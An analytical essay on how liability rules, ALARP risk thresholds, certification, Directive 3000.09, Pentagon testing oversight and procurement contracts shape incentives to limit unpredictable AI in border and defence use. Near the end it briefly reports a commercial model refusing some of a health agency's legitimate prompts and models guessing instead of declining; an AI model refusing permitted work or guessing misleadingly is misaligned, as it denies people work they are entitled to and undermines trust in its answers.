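Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, credits the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi with the first systematic analysis of how liability rules affect behaviour (*Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, 2002). Calabresi mostly took the goal to be minimising the combined cost of accidents and precautions, rather than the number of accidents. In Shavell's example, an accident would cost 100 and has a 15% chance of happening without precautions, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care has the lowest total cost, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

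If the person who causes an accident never has to pay for the harm, they will take no care, because even moderate care costs them 3 and saves them nothing. Under strict liability, they pay for the harm however careful they were. Their expected costs then equal society's, which are 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so they choose moderate care. Under negligence, they pay for the harm only if they took less care than the court requires. If the court requires moderate care, they can expect to pay 15 if they take no care and only 3 if they take moderate care, so they again choose moderate care.

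Under strict liability, a court needs to know the harm and who caused it, while under negligence it must also work out what precautions the person took and which ones were worth taking. By the American judge Learned Hand's formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the loss times the size of the loss. Courts tend to ignore precautions they cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, so drivers have less legal reason to take them. The effort a contractor puts into forecasting its system's errors could easily be a precaution of this kind.

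Courts also judge negligence by how carefully people do something, and rarely by how much of it they do. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. If the border agency doubled its referrals and handled each as carefully as before, it would cause roughly twice as many wrongful detentions without being negligent. Under strict liability it would pay roughly twice as much in damages, so it would have a reason to ask whether the extra referrals were worth making.

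A liability rule must also specify who is liable. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred a test based on the "cheapest cost avoider" to Hand's formula. The cheapest cost avoider is the party who can avoid the cost most cheaply. That is clearly not the traveller, who can do almost nothing. The contractor can test the system and the agency's officers can check its referrals, but Shavell warns that the idea of a single cheapest avoider fits only accidents that either party could prevent alone. Here the officers need the contractor's forecasts to know which referrals to doubt, and the forecasts prevent nothing unless the officers act on them. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, uses a mathematical model to reach a compatible result, that making the operator of an AI system liable can be desirable only if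 it leads the operator to monitor the system.

### The decision to test

Suppose each of the 400 wrongful detentions does £10,000 of harm, or £4 million a year. Only 100 are of a kind the contractor could have foreseen, such as those caused by names that resemble watch-list entries. The other 300 involve groups that nobody thought about, such as the commuting nurses. A year's testing would cost £1.5 million and halve both kinds, preventing £2 million of harm. Society would be £0.5 million better off, but the contractor compares the cost of testing with the damages it would avoid paying.

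| What the contractor pays for | Damages without tests | Damages with tests | Saving | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £0 | £0 | No |
| Foreseeable harm only | £1m | £0.5m | £0.5m | No |
| All harm (strict liability) | £4m | £2m | £2m | Yes |
| All harm, but one case in four is traced | £1m | £0.5m | £0.5m | No |
| The same, with damages multiplied by four | £4m | £2m | £2m | Yes |

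Strict liability works here even though the contractor cannot foresee the 300 individual detentions. The contractor only has to expect that the system will cause some unforeseen harm and that testing will reduce it.

The fourth row shows how secrecy weakens the incentive to test. If a detained traveller never learns that software was involved, the contractor pays nothing for that detention, even if it is legally liable. In this example, testing saves the contractor money only if investigators trace more than three-quarters of harms to the system. To make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit, Shavell proposes dividing damages by the chance of being sued, which would raise them to £40,000 for each traced detention. But a court would have to estimate how many cases go untraced, which secrecy makes difficult. If half were actually traced, fourfold damages would make the contractor pay for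 twice the harm it did, and it might spend too much on precautions. Multiplied damages also give a quarter of the victims four times their loss and the rest nothing. Better records would restore the incentive to test and allow more victims to be compensated.

The incentive also depends on what a court counts as harm. Much of the harm of a night in a cell is fear and humiliation, which courts find hard to value. If a court awarded £1,000 for the missed flight and lost wages and nothing for the fear and humiliation, testing would save a strictly liable contractor only £0.2 million.

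### When failing to test is negligent

A lawyer might object that negligence law already covers this case. Under Hand's formula, a contractor that skips £1.5 million of tests that would prevent £2 million of harm is negligent. Courts also generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to an article in Lawfare, so a recognised standard for predictability assessments would help a claimant. The incentive to test could be even stronger than under strict liability, because a contractor that tested would owe nothing for the 200 detentions that still happened. Its total cost would be £1.5 million, compared with £4 million if it did not test.

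Liability gives the contractor a financial reason to test only if the court counts the 300 unforeseen detentions. If it counts only foreseeable kinds of harm, skipping the tests looks reasonable, because they cost £1.5 million and prevent only £0.5 million of that harm. Even if the court finds the contractor negligent, it may limit damages to the 100 foreseeable detentions. The contractor would then pay £1 million, which is less than the tests cost.

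How much was foreseeable depends partly on how the court describes the harm. Shavell points out that any accident looks extremely unlikely if described in enough detail, such as a car hitting the eighteenth to twenty-seventh pickets of a neighbour's fence at 4:23 on a Tuesday. Anyone could foresee that a poorly tested system would pick out some innocent people, even if perhaps no one could have foreseen that it would pick out commuting nurses. Courts might well use the broader description, because the accidents they treat as unforeseeable in Anglo-American law are mostly freakish.

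One argument for excusing harm that nobody thought of is that a penalty cannot influence a person who never considered the risk. Shavell finds this excuse acceptable in some cases, but notes that as a policy it gives people less reason to think through what might happen and encourages them to hide from courts what they did consider. With unpredictable AI, the weaker incentive to think ahead seems the more serious problem, because testing is largely meant to find risks that nobody has considered.

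Uncertainty about what a court will require can also distort precautions. A doctor who listened carefully to a patient's heart may order an unnecessary electrocardiogram because the test is easier to prove later than the listening. A contractor might pay for a well-known benchmark that looks good in court and neglect the forecasts of wrongful detention that would actually help the officers.

### Useful systems that strict liability could deter

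Strict liability may also keep valuable systems off the market. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis of liability for general-purpose AI models partly for this reason. A strictly liable developer pays for the harm its model does but cannot charge everyone who benefits from the model. Suppose the border contractor makes £3 million a year before it pays for tests or damages. Under strict liability, tests and damages would cost it £3.5 million, so it would withdraw the system even if catching smugglers was worth £20 million a year to the public.

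This objection is weaker when a government is the customer, because the agency buys on behalf of the public that benefits. The contractor can raise its price by £3.5 million, and an agency that values the system at £20 million should be willing to pay. If the agency does not think the system is worth the higher price, perhaps it should not use the system. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose model that benefits many people who never buy it.

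Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises the related concern that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their costs of insuring against injury by more than the safety gain is worth. This concern is reasonable for consumer products but applies less here, because the detained travellers did not buy the system and would bear any increase in its price mostly as taxpayers.

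### Firms that cannot pay and agencies that pay with public money

A firm cannot lose more than it owns, which weakens its incentive to prevent larger losses. Suppose the contractor is a start-up with £3 million. If it does not test, it owes £4 million and loses everything. If it tests, it spends £1.5 million and then owes £2 million with only £1.5 million left, so it still loses everything. In this example, a firm with less than £3.5 million gains nothing by testing, although its tests would prevent as much harm as a rich firm's.

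Large companies have the same problem with disasters. Shavell's example is an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which would matter only in an accident that cost far more than the owner could pay. The equivalent in defence would be a safeguard against a very rare failure that kills hundreds of people. His remedies include requiring a minimum level of assets, regulating the risk directly, and making another party liable as well. If a large defence contractor had to pay for a start-up's errors, it would have a reason to supervise the start-up's testing, and probably the staff to do it.

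Government agencies can usually pay damages, but the officials who decide whether to test don't pay them personally. If damages come from a central government fund, the agency's own budget may not change. If they come out of its budget, it may cut something else, such as the number of officers who check referrals. Shavell notes a similar difficulty with punishing a company, where employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong may bear part of the cost. Agencies also care about things other than money. A minister who has to explain 400 wrongful detentions in Parliament may order tests that weren't justified on financial grounds, but that pressure depends on somebody finding out that the detentions were wrongful.

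This affects who should be liable. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, makes the case for strict liability depend partly on the AI company being the cheapest "deterrable" cost avoider, where "deterrable" means that liability would change its behavior. Even if border officers could prevent a mistaken detention more cheaply than engineers, making their agency liable achieves little if having to pay damages does not change what it does. It may be better to hold the contractor liable, since damages do influence its behavior, and let it insist on checks by officers as a condition of supplying the system.

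### Why it can pay not to look

A good test shows where the errors fall, so it can make foreseeable some of the harm that the table assumed would stay unforeseeable. Suppose that a contractor pays only for harm it could foresee, and that its tests halve the detentions to 200 and show who the remaining victims are likely to be. All 200 detentions are now foreseeable, so the contractor's damages rise from £1 million to £2 million, and the tests themselves cost £1.5 million. Testing has prevented £2 million of harm but raised the contractor's total cost from £1 million to £3.5 million.

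Investigating a safer design may also give a court proof that such a design was possible, as Shavell observes, so a firm leaves less evidence if it never investigates. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This especially worries him because society relies heavily on those developers to discover the risks, and he concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need powers to make sure the developers investigate.

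In theory, strict liability should remove a firm's reason to stay ignorant of a risk, because the firm pays for the harm whether or not it knew. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise two earlier analyses that reached this result for cases without insurance. Those analyses disagreed more about negligence. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, concluded that the outcome depends on the details of the rule, including whether a court considers the decision to stay uninformed. Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can even give people too much reason to seek information, because anyone who meets the court's standard avoids liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that insurance can make ignorance worthwhile under either strict liability or negligence.

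The result for strict liability also assumes that learning about a risk does not make a lawsuit more likely to succeed. Suppose test records help investigators trace one detention in two instead of one in four. The contractor then pays for a quarter of £4 million without tests, or half of £2 million with them. Both come to £1 million, so the tests save it nothing. A law requiring every contractor to keep such records would remove this advantage of not testing.

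### What developers did without much legal pressure

Some developers have limited unpredictability anyway. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies building AI systems for civilian use. All six were concerned about unpredictable behaviour. A developer of healthcare software said the company had "even cut some functionalities" to make its system more predictable, and that this had reduced the number of results it could not explain. Two others, at a process-industry software company and a consultancy, said narrowing or cutting functions was one way they dealt with mistakes.

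The researchers recorded "no clear driver" for the steps that four of the six people took to prevent unpredictable behaviour. For the other two, they recorded the company's own needs. Customers' needs, money and legislation appeared as reasons for dealing with mistakes after release, but not for preventing them. The developers also left the main responsibility for avoiding harm with the user. For example, they thought a doctor should question the system's advice.

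Six interviews at civilian firms are weak evidence of how a defence contractor would behave. General-purpose models have also made it more costly to remove functions since those interviews. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that AI's great promise lies in its generality, but that engineers cannot anticipate and test every use of a large language model. A hospital tool may still sell well with fewer functions, but customers of a general-purpose model are paying partly for its range of functions.

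In the more recent Artificial Analysis results, some leading models still guess more often than they decline to answer, which suggests that the market does little to penalize guessing. One reason for the guessing may be that developers gain nothing by training models to decline when so many benchmarks give no credit for it.

### Competition and urgency

In an ordinary market, well-informed customers can make firms careful even without liability. In another of Shavell's examples, a careless firm sells a product for 10, and each buyer can expect to lose 9 in accidents. A careful firm charges 12, and its buyers can expect to lose only 3. Buyers who know this choose the careful firm, because its product costs them 15 in total rather than 19. A border agency that knows the risks just as well may choose the careless firm, because the losses fall on travellers. If the agency does not have to compensate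 them, it compares only the prices, 10 and 12, and the contractor that paid for testing loses the sale.

An agency has a stronger incentive to invest in predictability when errors harm its own people or mission. An army whose drones might hit its own troops has a strong reason to pay for predictability, regardless of its legal liability for damages. The incentive is likely to be weakest when the victims are foreigners or suspects, who have little influence over the agency and may never learn what happened.

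When a system is needed urgently, delay adds to the cost of testing. Suppose testing the traveller system would take three months, and the system is worth £8 million a year to the public. The delay would cost £2 million, bringing the full cost of testing to £3.5 million, which is more than the £2 million of harm it would prevent. On these figures, launching the system untested is the better choice, and in wartime speed may be worth far more. The danger is that the people who want to launch are often the ones who estimate what speed is worth, while nobody has measured the harm from launching untested. A commander who believes a rival is also skipping tests may feel there is no time to measure it. NSPM-11's emphasis on speed adds to the pressure.

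An agency can reduce the losses from delay by launching at one airport first. It would get some of the benefit immediately and learn how the system behaves with real passengers before expanding, although passengers at that airport would bear more of the risk than others.

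## Approval before use: risk thresholds, certification and independent testing

A trial at one airport protects travellers elsewhere only if someone can refuse to let the system be used more widely. If an agency needs approval before deploying a system, the contractor has to show that the system behaves predictably or lose the sale. Under strict liability, the start-up with £3 million gained nothing by testing, because damages would bankrupt it either way. If its contract is worth £3 million a year and depends on passing tests that cost £1.5 million, the same firm has good reason to pay for them. This incentive doesn't depend on anyone tracing a detention to the software or proving in court what the contractor could have foreseen.

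How well approval before use works depends on what the approver asks for. An approver could have the contractor forecast how many travellers of each kind officers will wrongly detain during a three-month trial, and refuse approval if the count falls outside the forecast range. The approver would have to limit the width of the range, because a contractor that predicts between zero and a thousand wrongful detentions will nearly always be right. A contractor that has passed has little reason to keep improving unless its approval can expire.

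### How ALARP sets a threshold

ALARP, the rule that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, comes from British safety law. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions:

- Intolerable: the activity has to stop or change, whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. The guideline limit is a one in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and one in 10,000 for members of the public.
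- Tolerable: people may run the risk for the sake of a benefit, provided that whoever creates it has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.
- Broadly acceptable: the risk is so low that regulators do not usually ask for more. The guideline is a chance of death below one in a million a year.

In the tolerable region, the test is gross disproportion. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly out of proportion to the risk, and that the owner had to prove this.

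Suppose the traveller system screens 20 million border crossings a year, so its 400 wrongful detentions amount to one in 50,000 crossings. Suppose also that the agency treats an annual risk of wrongful detention above one in 1,000 as intolerable for any traveller. A tourist who crosses twice a year faces a risk of one in 25,000, well within the limit. A nurse who commutes across the border and crosses 400 times a year faces a risk of about one in 125, even if the system is no more likely to flag a nurse at any one crossing than anyone else. The agency would have to change how it treats commuters before it considered the cost.

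For other travellers it would weigh costs against benefits. The tests must go ahead, since they cost £1.5 million and prevent £2 million of harm. Suppose that having a second officer check every detention would cost £1.8 million a year and prevent another £1 million of harm. Under Learned Hand's formula, the agency could skip the check without being negligent. To skip it under ALARP, the agency would have to show that a cost of 1.8 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, which would be difficult. British regulators have no fixed multiple for gross disproportion. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the nuclear inspectorate suggested about two for low risks to the public and about ten for high ones.

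Taddeo and colleagues proposed ALARP as the basis for assessing the risk from the predictability problem in human-machine teams. The agency would assess its officers and the software together, and the risk to reduce would include correct but unwanted outcomes, such as the referral of the relief workers. More serious decisions call for lower risk, so a system that only assigns people to passport desks could be fairly unpredictable and still pass, while one that tells officers whom to detain would need much stronger evidence. Safety regulators usually count deaths and injuries, but there is no agreed unit for the harm of a night in a cell or a place on a watch list. Somebody has to choose figures like the £10,000 per detention and the one in 1,000 limit, and those choices may determine the result of the assessment.

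### When nobody knows the probability

Both steps of ALARP require a probability, first to place a risk in a region and then to work out how much harm a precaution would prevent. Regulators developed the rule for hazards with a long record, such as rockfalls, but nobody knew the probability of an earthquake that makes relief workers look like smugglers.

An approver could treat the highest probability consistent with the tests as the risk. If a system completes 30,000 runs without a disaster, the approver can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, and can use that figure. This works only if the test cases resemble those in service. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study of whether Britain's nuclear safety rules suit machine learning, illustrates how two defects in a learned classifier can lie between test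 cases, so that even robust testing misses them. The study found the regulator's safety principles strong, but concluded that the guidance beneath them needs interpretation and additional reasoning before anyone can apply it meaningfully to AI.

The agency can also use its past systems to estimate roughly how likely unforeseen errors are. If three of its last ten systems produced errors in a group that nobody had considered, it would be unwise to assume a probability of zero for the eleventh. The estimate does not identify the next group, but it helps justify paying for tests that might.

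An agency can also limit the harm without knowing the probability. Suppose the software has to stop and alert a supervisor after it has referred 20 people bound for the same province in one evening. The supervisor would hear about the earthquake after 20 referrals instead of several hundred, even though nobody had predicted it. The nuclear study discusses a similar safeguard, in which a separate safety system monitors the learned component. Such limits are more useful for systems that do harm a little at a time than for a missile, which can do all of its harm in one launch.

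If none of these methods gives a usable limit, ALARP still places the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. An approver can treat a risk as intolerable until someone measures it, so contractors no longer benefit from leaving risks unmeasured. This seems to be the most useful part of the rule for unpredictable AI, although it means rejecting some systems that would have worked well.

### Safety cases and certificates for teams

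A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the traveller system, the main claim might be that officers will wrongly detain no more than 200 people a year at a particular airport. Supporting claims, each with its own evidence, would cover the software's error rate, the officers' checks and how soon the agency would notice a change in passengers. If the airport adds a route, a reviewer can see which claims no longer hold.

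A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that those who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because Nimrods had flown for 30 years.

After that review, the MoD set up a system of duty holders, officers who are personally accountable for risks to life. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes how the system works in the Royal Navy. Those responsible for a piece of equipment defend its safety case and obtain a certificate from the Naval Authority. Separate training authorities make sure the crew can operate it, and the commanding officer brings crew and equipment together as a human-machine team. The arrangement resembles the one for civilian roads,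 where the car has a roadworthiness certificate and the driver has a licence.

If a ship needs to depart from the navy's safety rules for military gain, its commanding officer can accept minor risks but must refer major ones to a more senior duty holder. In an emergency, the commanding officer may go ahead without consent, and is then accountable whatever the level of risk to life. A contractor that wants the navy to accept an unpredictable system therefore has to persuade a named officer to take responsibility for it.

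Spayne and colleagues argue that AI does not fit this division between machine and crew. Engineers cannot use the normal software grades to certify a system whose decisions they cannot predict, and people who train sailors are not equipped to validate training data. They therefore propose a third kind of certificate, for a system that is "safe to operate itself safely". When they published, the model was hypothetical and they were still checking it through interviews. Their early analysis suggests that some autonomous systems will never qualify, and that developers should first ask whether a job needs autonomy at all. In 20 interviews with defence and industry staff, most participants confused automated systems with autonomous ones. This is a concern for any approval process that depends on the difference.

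Certifying the team as a whole would mean testing the people and the software together. Even if the border agency's software had an acceptable error rate and its officers passed an exam, the officers might still approve, without checking, every referral that the software marks as certain. Only a joint trial would reveal this. The certificate would also have to lapse after a major software update, or if the agency doubled the number of referrals each officer handles.

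### Impact assessments and weapons reviews

An impact assessment examines who a system could harm, and how, before an agency commits to using it. British data protection law already requires one when using personal data is likely to put people at high risk, and the organisation must consult the data protection regulator if it cannot reduce that risk enough. The border agency would probably have to carry one out. If the assessment also covered unpredictability, as Taddeo and colleagues recommend, the agency might have to list the groups left out of the tests and what would happen to them if the software were wrong. The list would take little effort to write, but it would change little if the person who signs the assessment is also under pressure to launch the system.

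Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether commanders can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

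The last question is difficult to answer about a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. A lawyer who asks how often a drone mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier needs a reasonably good answer from its engineers, which gives the developer a reason to produce one. However, the state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. It also only has to consider normal or expected use, so the review need not cover outcomes that the reviewers did not foresee. The United Kingdom is bound by Article 36. The United States never ratified the protocol, but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Article 36 does not cover border software, and it is less clear whether software that recommends targets to a human commander counts as a means or method of warfare.

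### The British rules for dependable AI

JSP 936, the MoD's policy on dependable AI, applies the ministry's five ethical principles throughout a system's life: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Reliability is the closest to predictability, because it requires a system to perform as expected within acceptable limits. The ministry also wants people to review those limits as a system learns or moves to a new setting.

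A project team must show that it has assessed the ethical risks of its system, in addition to the usual safety and legal work. Responsible AI Senior Officers in the main defence organisations oversee compliance, and the most serious cases can go to ministers. Duty holders still decide on risks to life. All of these people work for the government that wants the system, and so does the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's internal safety regulator. Contractors may well find the process demanding, but the ministry itself decides on any exception to JSP 936, and no outside body can stop it from relaxing the process for an urgent project.

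### Directive 3000.09

The United States has a more specific approval process for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior approval for such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary responsible for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary responsible for research must also approve development, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition must also approve fielding.

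These officials look for evidence from realistic tests that the weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask the operator. "As anticipated" comes close to requiring predictability, and is stricter in this respect than the four qualities in NSPM-11. Still, the directive does not require anyone to record a numerical forecast and score it.

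A modified weapon needs fresh approval at both stages if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. This is a sensible way to handle updates in principle, but somebody has to decide when a new version of a model is substantially different, and a small change in code can produce a large change in behaviour.

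CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that, contrary to common belief, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including cyber weapons and certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on these waivers among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

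The department last revised the directive in January 2023. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, thought the revision made the process clearer without changing much of its substance. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the changes were not radical, but considered the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. The senior review gives contractors a strong incentive to limit unpredictability if it sometimes refuses approval, but hardly any if it approves everything. The public cannot tell which it does, because the Pentagon has said it cannot comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, 2023).

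The directive may also miss the most important current uses of AI in war. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) inside an autonomous weapon. But such models already help to choose targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven software, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If a person makes the final decision to strike, the directive does not count the software as an autonomous weapon, however little time that person has to check the target.

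Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's proposal to extend the directive to mission planning. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Either change would fit the recommendation to regulate the human-machine team, but would also greatly increase the number of systems that senior officials must review, unless the Pentagon let them delegate the simpler cases.

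### The missing update

The update that NSPM-11 ordered was due by 3 September 2026. Three months later, no updated version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or chosen not to publish the new text. Either way, the 2023 version remains the only public guide to what a developer must show. The White House also ordered annual reviews of the directive. *Defining Autonomy* points out that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could keep the tests up to date, but a contractor whose weapon takes five years to build may worry that the requirements will change several times before it is finished.

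A week after the President signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce those risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill (Coons and Reed, 2026), would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. This would matter even if the required tests stayed the same, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute.

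There is a reasonable case for changing the text. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapon" means and that the definitions need an update. If the boundary is unclear, a contractor can describe its product as decision support and avoid the review. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has kept changing how it approves other weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a memo in November to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones.

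### Thirty days and a board for removing barriers

The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 calls for the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry explain that the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on its face the board's power might extend to it, though the directive has its own waiver procedure.

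In a speech that month, Hegseth said that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This argument has some merit. A model that waits a year for approval may be well behind what an adversary can buy, and analysts who have to wait will go on making mistakes with older tools. Some approval steps also add delay without finding any faults. Kane and Chaudhry, who are critical of the strategy, agree that the Pentagon needed to remove many of its old barriers.

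Testing does not always slow a project down. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. It made 13 recommendations to bring Pentagon practice closer to theirs. An agency that has kept its old test cases can run many of them on a new model within days. Thirty days may be plenty for testing a model that summarises supply reports, but not for the three-month test of the traveller system, let alone a trial with commanders in realistic conditions.

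Kane and Chaudhry think rushing an evaluation can backfire, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then stop using it. They also note that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and has said nothing about their status, which suggests that approval was not the only thing slowing it down. They overstate NSPM-11 when they say it requires new models to be deployed within a month. Its public text calls for access "without delay" but sets no such deadline. It also orders plans for an AI test range, if money is available.

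Continued monitoring could make up for a short test before use, but only if someone is assigned to do it. The GAO surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects for a report published in October 2026. Officials on six projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment, NPR reported. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so those three may not have decided yet.

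### An independent tester with fewer staff

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them, because the people who want a system often judge it too kindly. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a 30 June GAO audit of the office. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

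In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. By September, staffing had partly recovered to 45 posts. The office's full list of programmes, including those on slower routes, fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing or been merged with others, so the fall does not mean that 92 weapons missed a check they needed. Still, the remaining staff told the GAO that they were covering more programmes, often outside their expertise. The office also lost two directorates, one of which had dealt with emerging technologies.

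These figures cover weapons of all kinds, and the GAO identified a risk of undetected faults but did not confirm that any had reached troops. The fast track is outside the office's formal mandate, and the office's staff warned that the armed services could use it to sidestep testing required by law. A developer of unpredictable AI that expects its system to do badly in an independent test has a reason to prefer this route, where the office oversees only about one programme in seven. The GAO asked whether Congress should add fast-track programmes to the office's legal mandate, which would remove much of the route's advantage for such a developer.

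### Checks before a model goes on sale

Some testing of general-purpose models can take place before the Pentagon's 30 days begin. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. If a developer granted the full period, evaluators could have 60 days with a model before the Pentagon's deadline for adopting it. However, they would be testing the model without the documents, tools and operators that an agency will add.

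Because the framework is voluntary, it gives a developer a reason to limit unpredictability only if bad results have consequences for it, such as a delayed release or a lost government sale. The developer would also have to know that the evaluators measure predictability. Otherwise it may become more cautious in general without making its model easier to predict.

Developers can also require a model to pass their own tests before they release it. Such tests give engineers a reason to limit unpredictability if the company is willing to delay a launch. An agency would want the tests to check that the model stays within the tasks users have authorised, because the agency cannot easily predict the actions of a system that goes beyond its instructions.

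However, the company sets its own standard and can waive it. Passing is also weak evidence of qualities the test does not cover. Even a leading model may guess more often than it declines to answer, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the Artificial Analysis test, so an intelligence agency that wants a model to decline rather than guess when it lacks the answer has to test for that itself.

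## Contract terms that reward or penalise suppliers

An agency can also write its requirements for a system into the contract and pay less if the system falls short. Purchasing is the most direct way for a government to influence developers that civilian AI laws do not reach. The EU's AI Act may not apply to software that a contractor sells only to a security service, but the contract still binds the contractor. The agency needs no new statute, can set terms for one system at one airport, and can withhold payment without first showing that the software led to a detention. Governments also have little choice but to buy from companies, which produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. That figure is from a Stanford University count cited in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study of 13 purchases by US agencies.

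Contracts can hold suppliers accountable only to a limited extent. A contract mostly binds the parties that sign it, so a wrongly detained traveller usually cannot enforce it. A developer with plenty of other customers can refuse the terms, and one that accepts them will probably charge more to cover the risk.

### What each clause can do

A performance warranty is a supplier's promise that its system will meet a stated standard, with a refund or free repair if it does not. If the border contractor promises that nine in ten referrals will be right, it has warranted accuracy. To warrant predictability, it would have to guarantee a forecast of errors, such as 900 to 1,100 wrong referrals in the year, with no more than 150 of them commuters. It would probably refuse to promise a number of detentions, because the officers also affect that number. It might agree if the agency promised in return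 to limit how many referrals each officer handles an hour. The contract would then cover the whole human-machine team.

The Pentagon first funded Maven, which picks out potential targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the software quickly. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that, as a result, they could not hold suppliers to account for the work due each week. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

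A warranty needs to state the range of operating conditions it covers, such as which airports, document types and passenger numbers. Outside that range, the agency knows it has no forecast to rely on. A contractor can abuse the clause by setting the range so narrowly that the warranty hardly ever applies, so the agency should compare the range with its own traffic before signing.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a mismatch of this kind. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the refusals. A list of the tasks the commercial version would and would not perform might have revealed the problem before staff encountered it.

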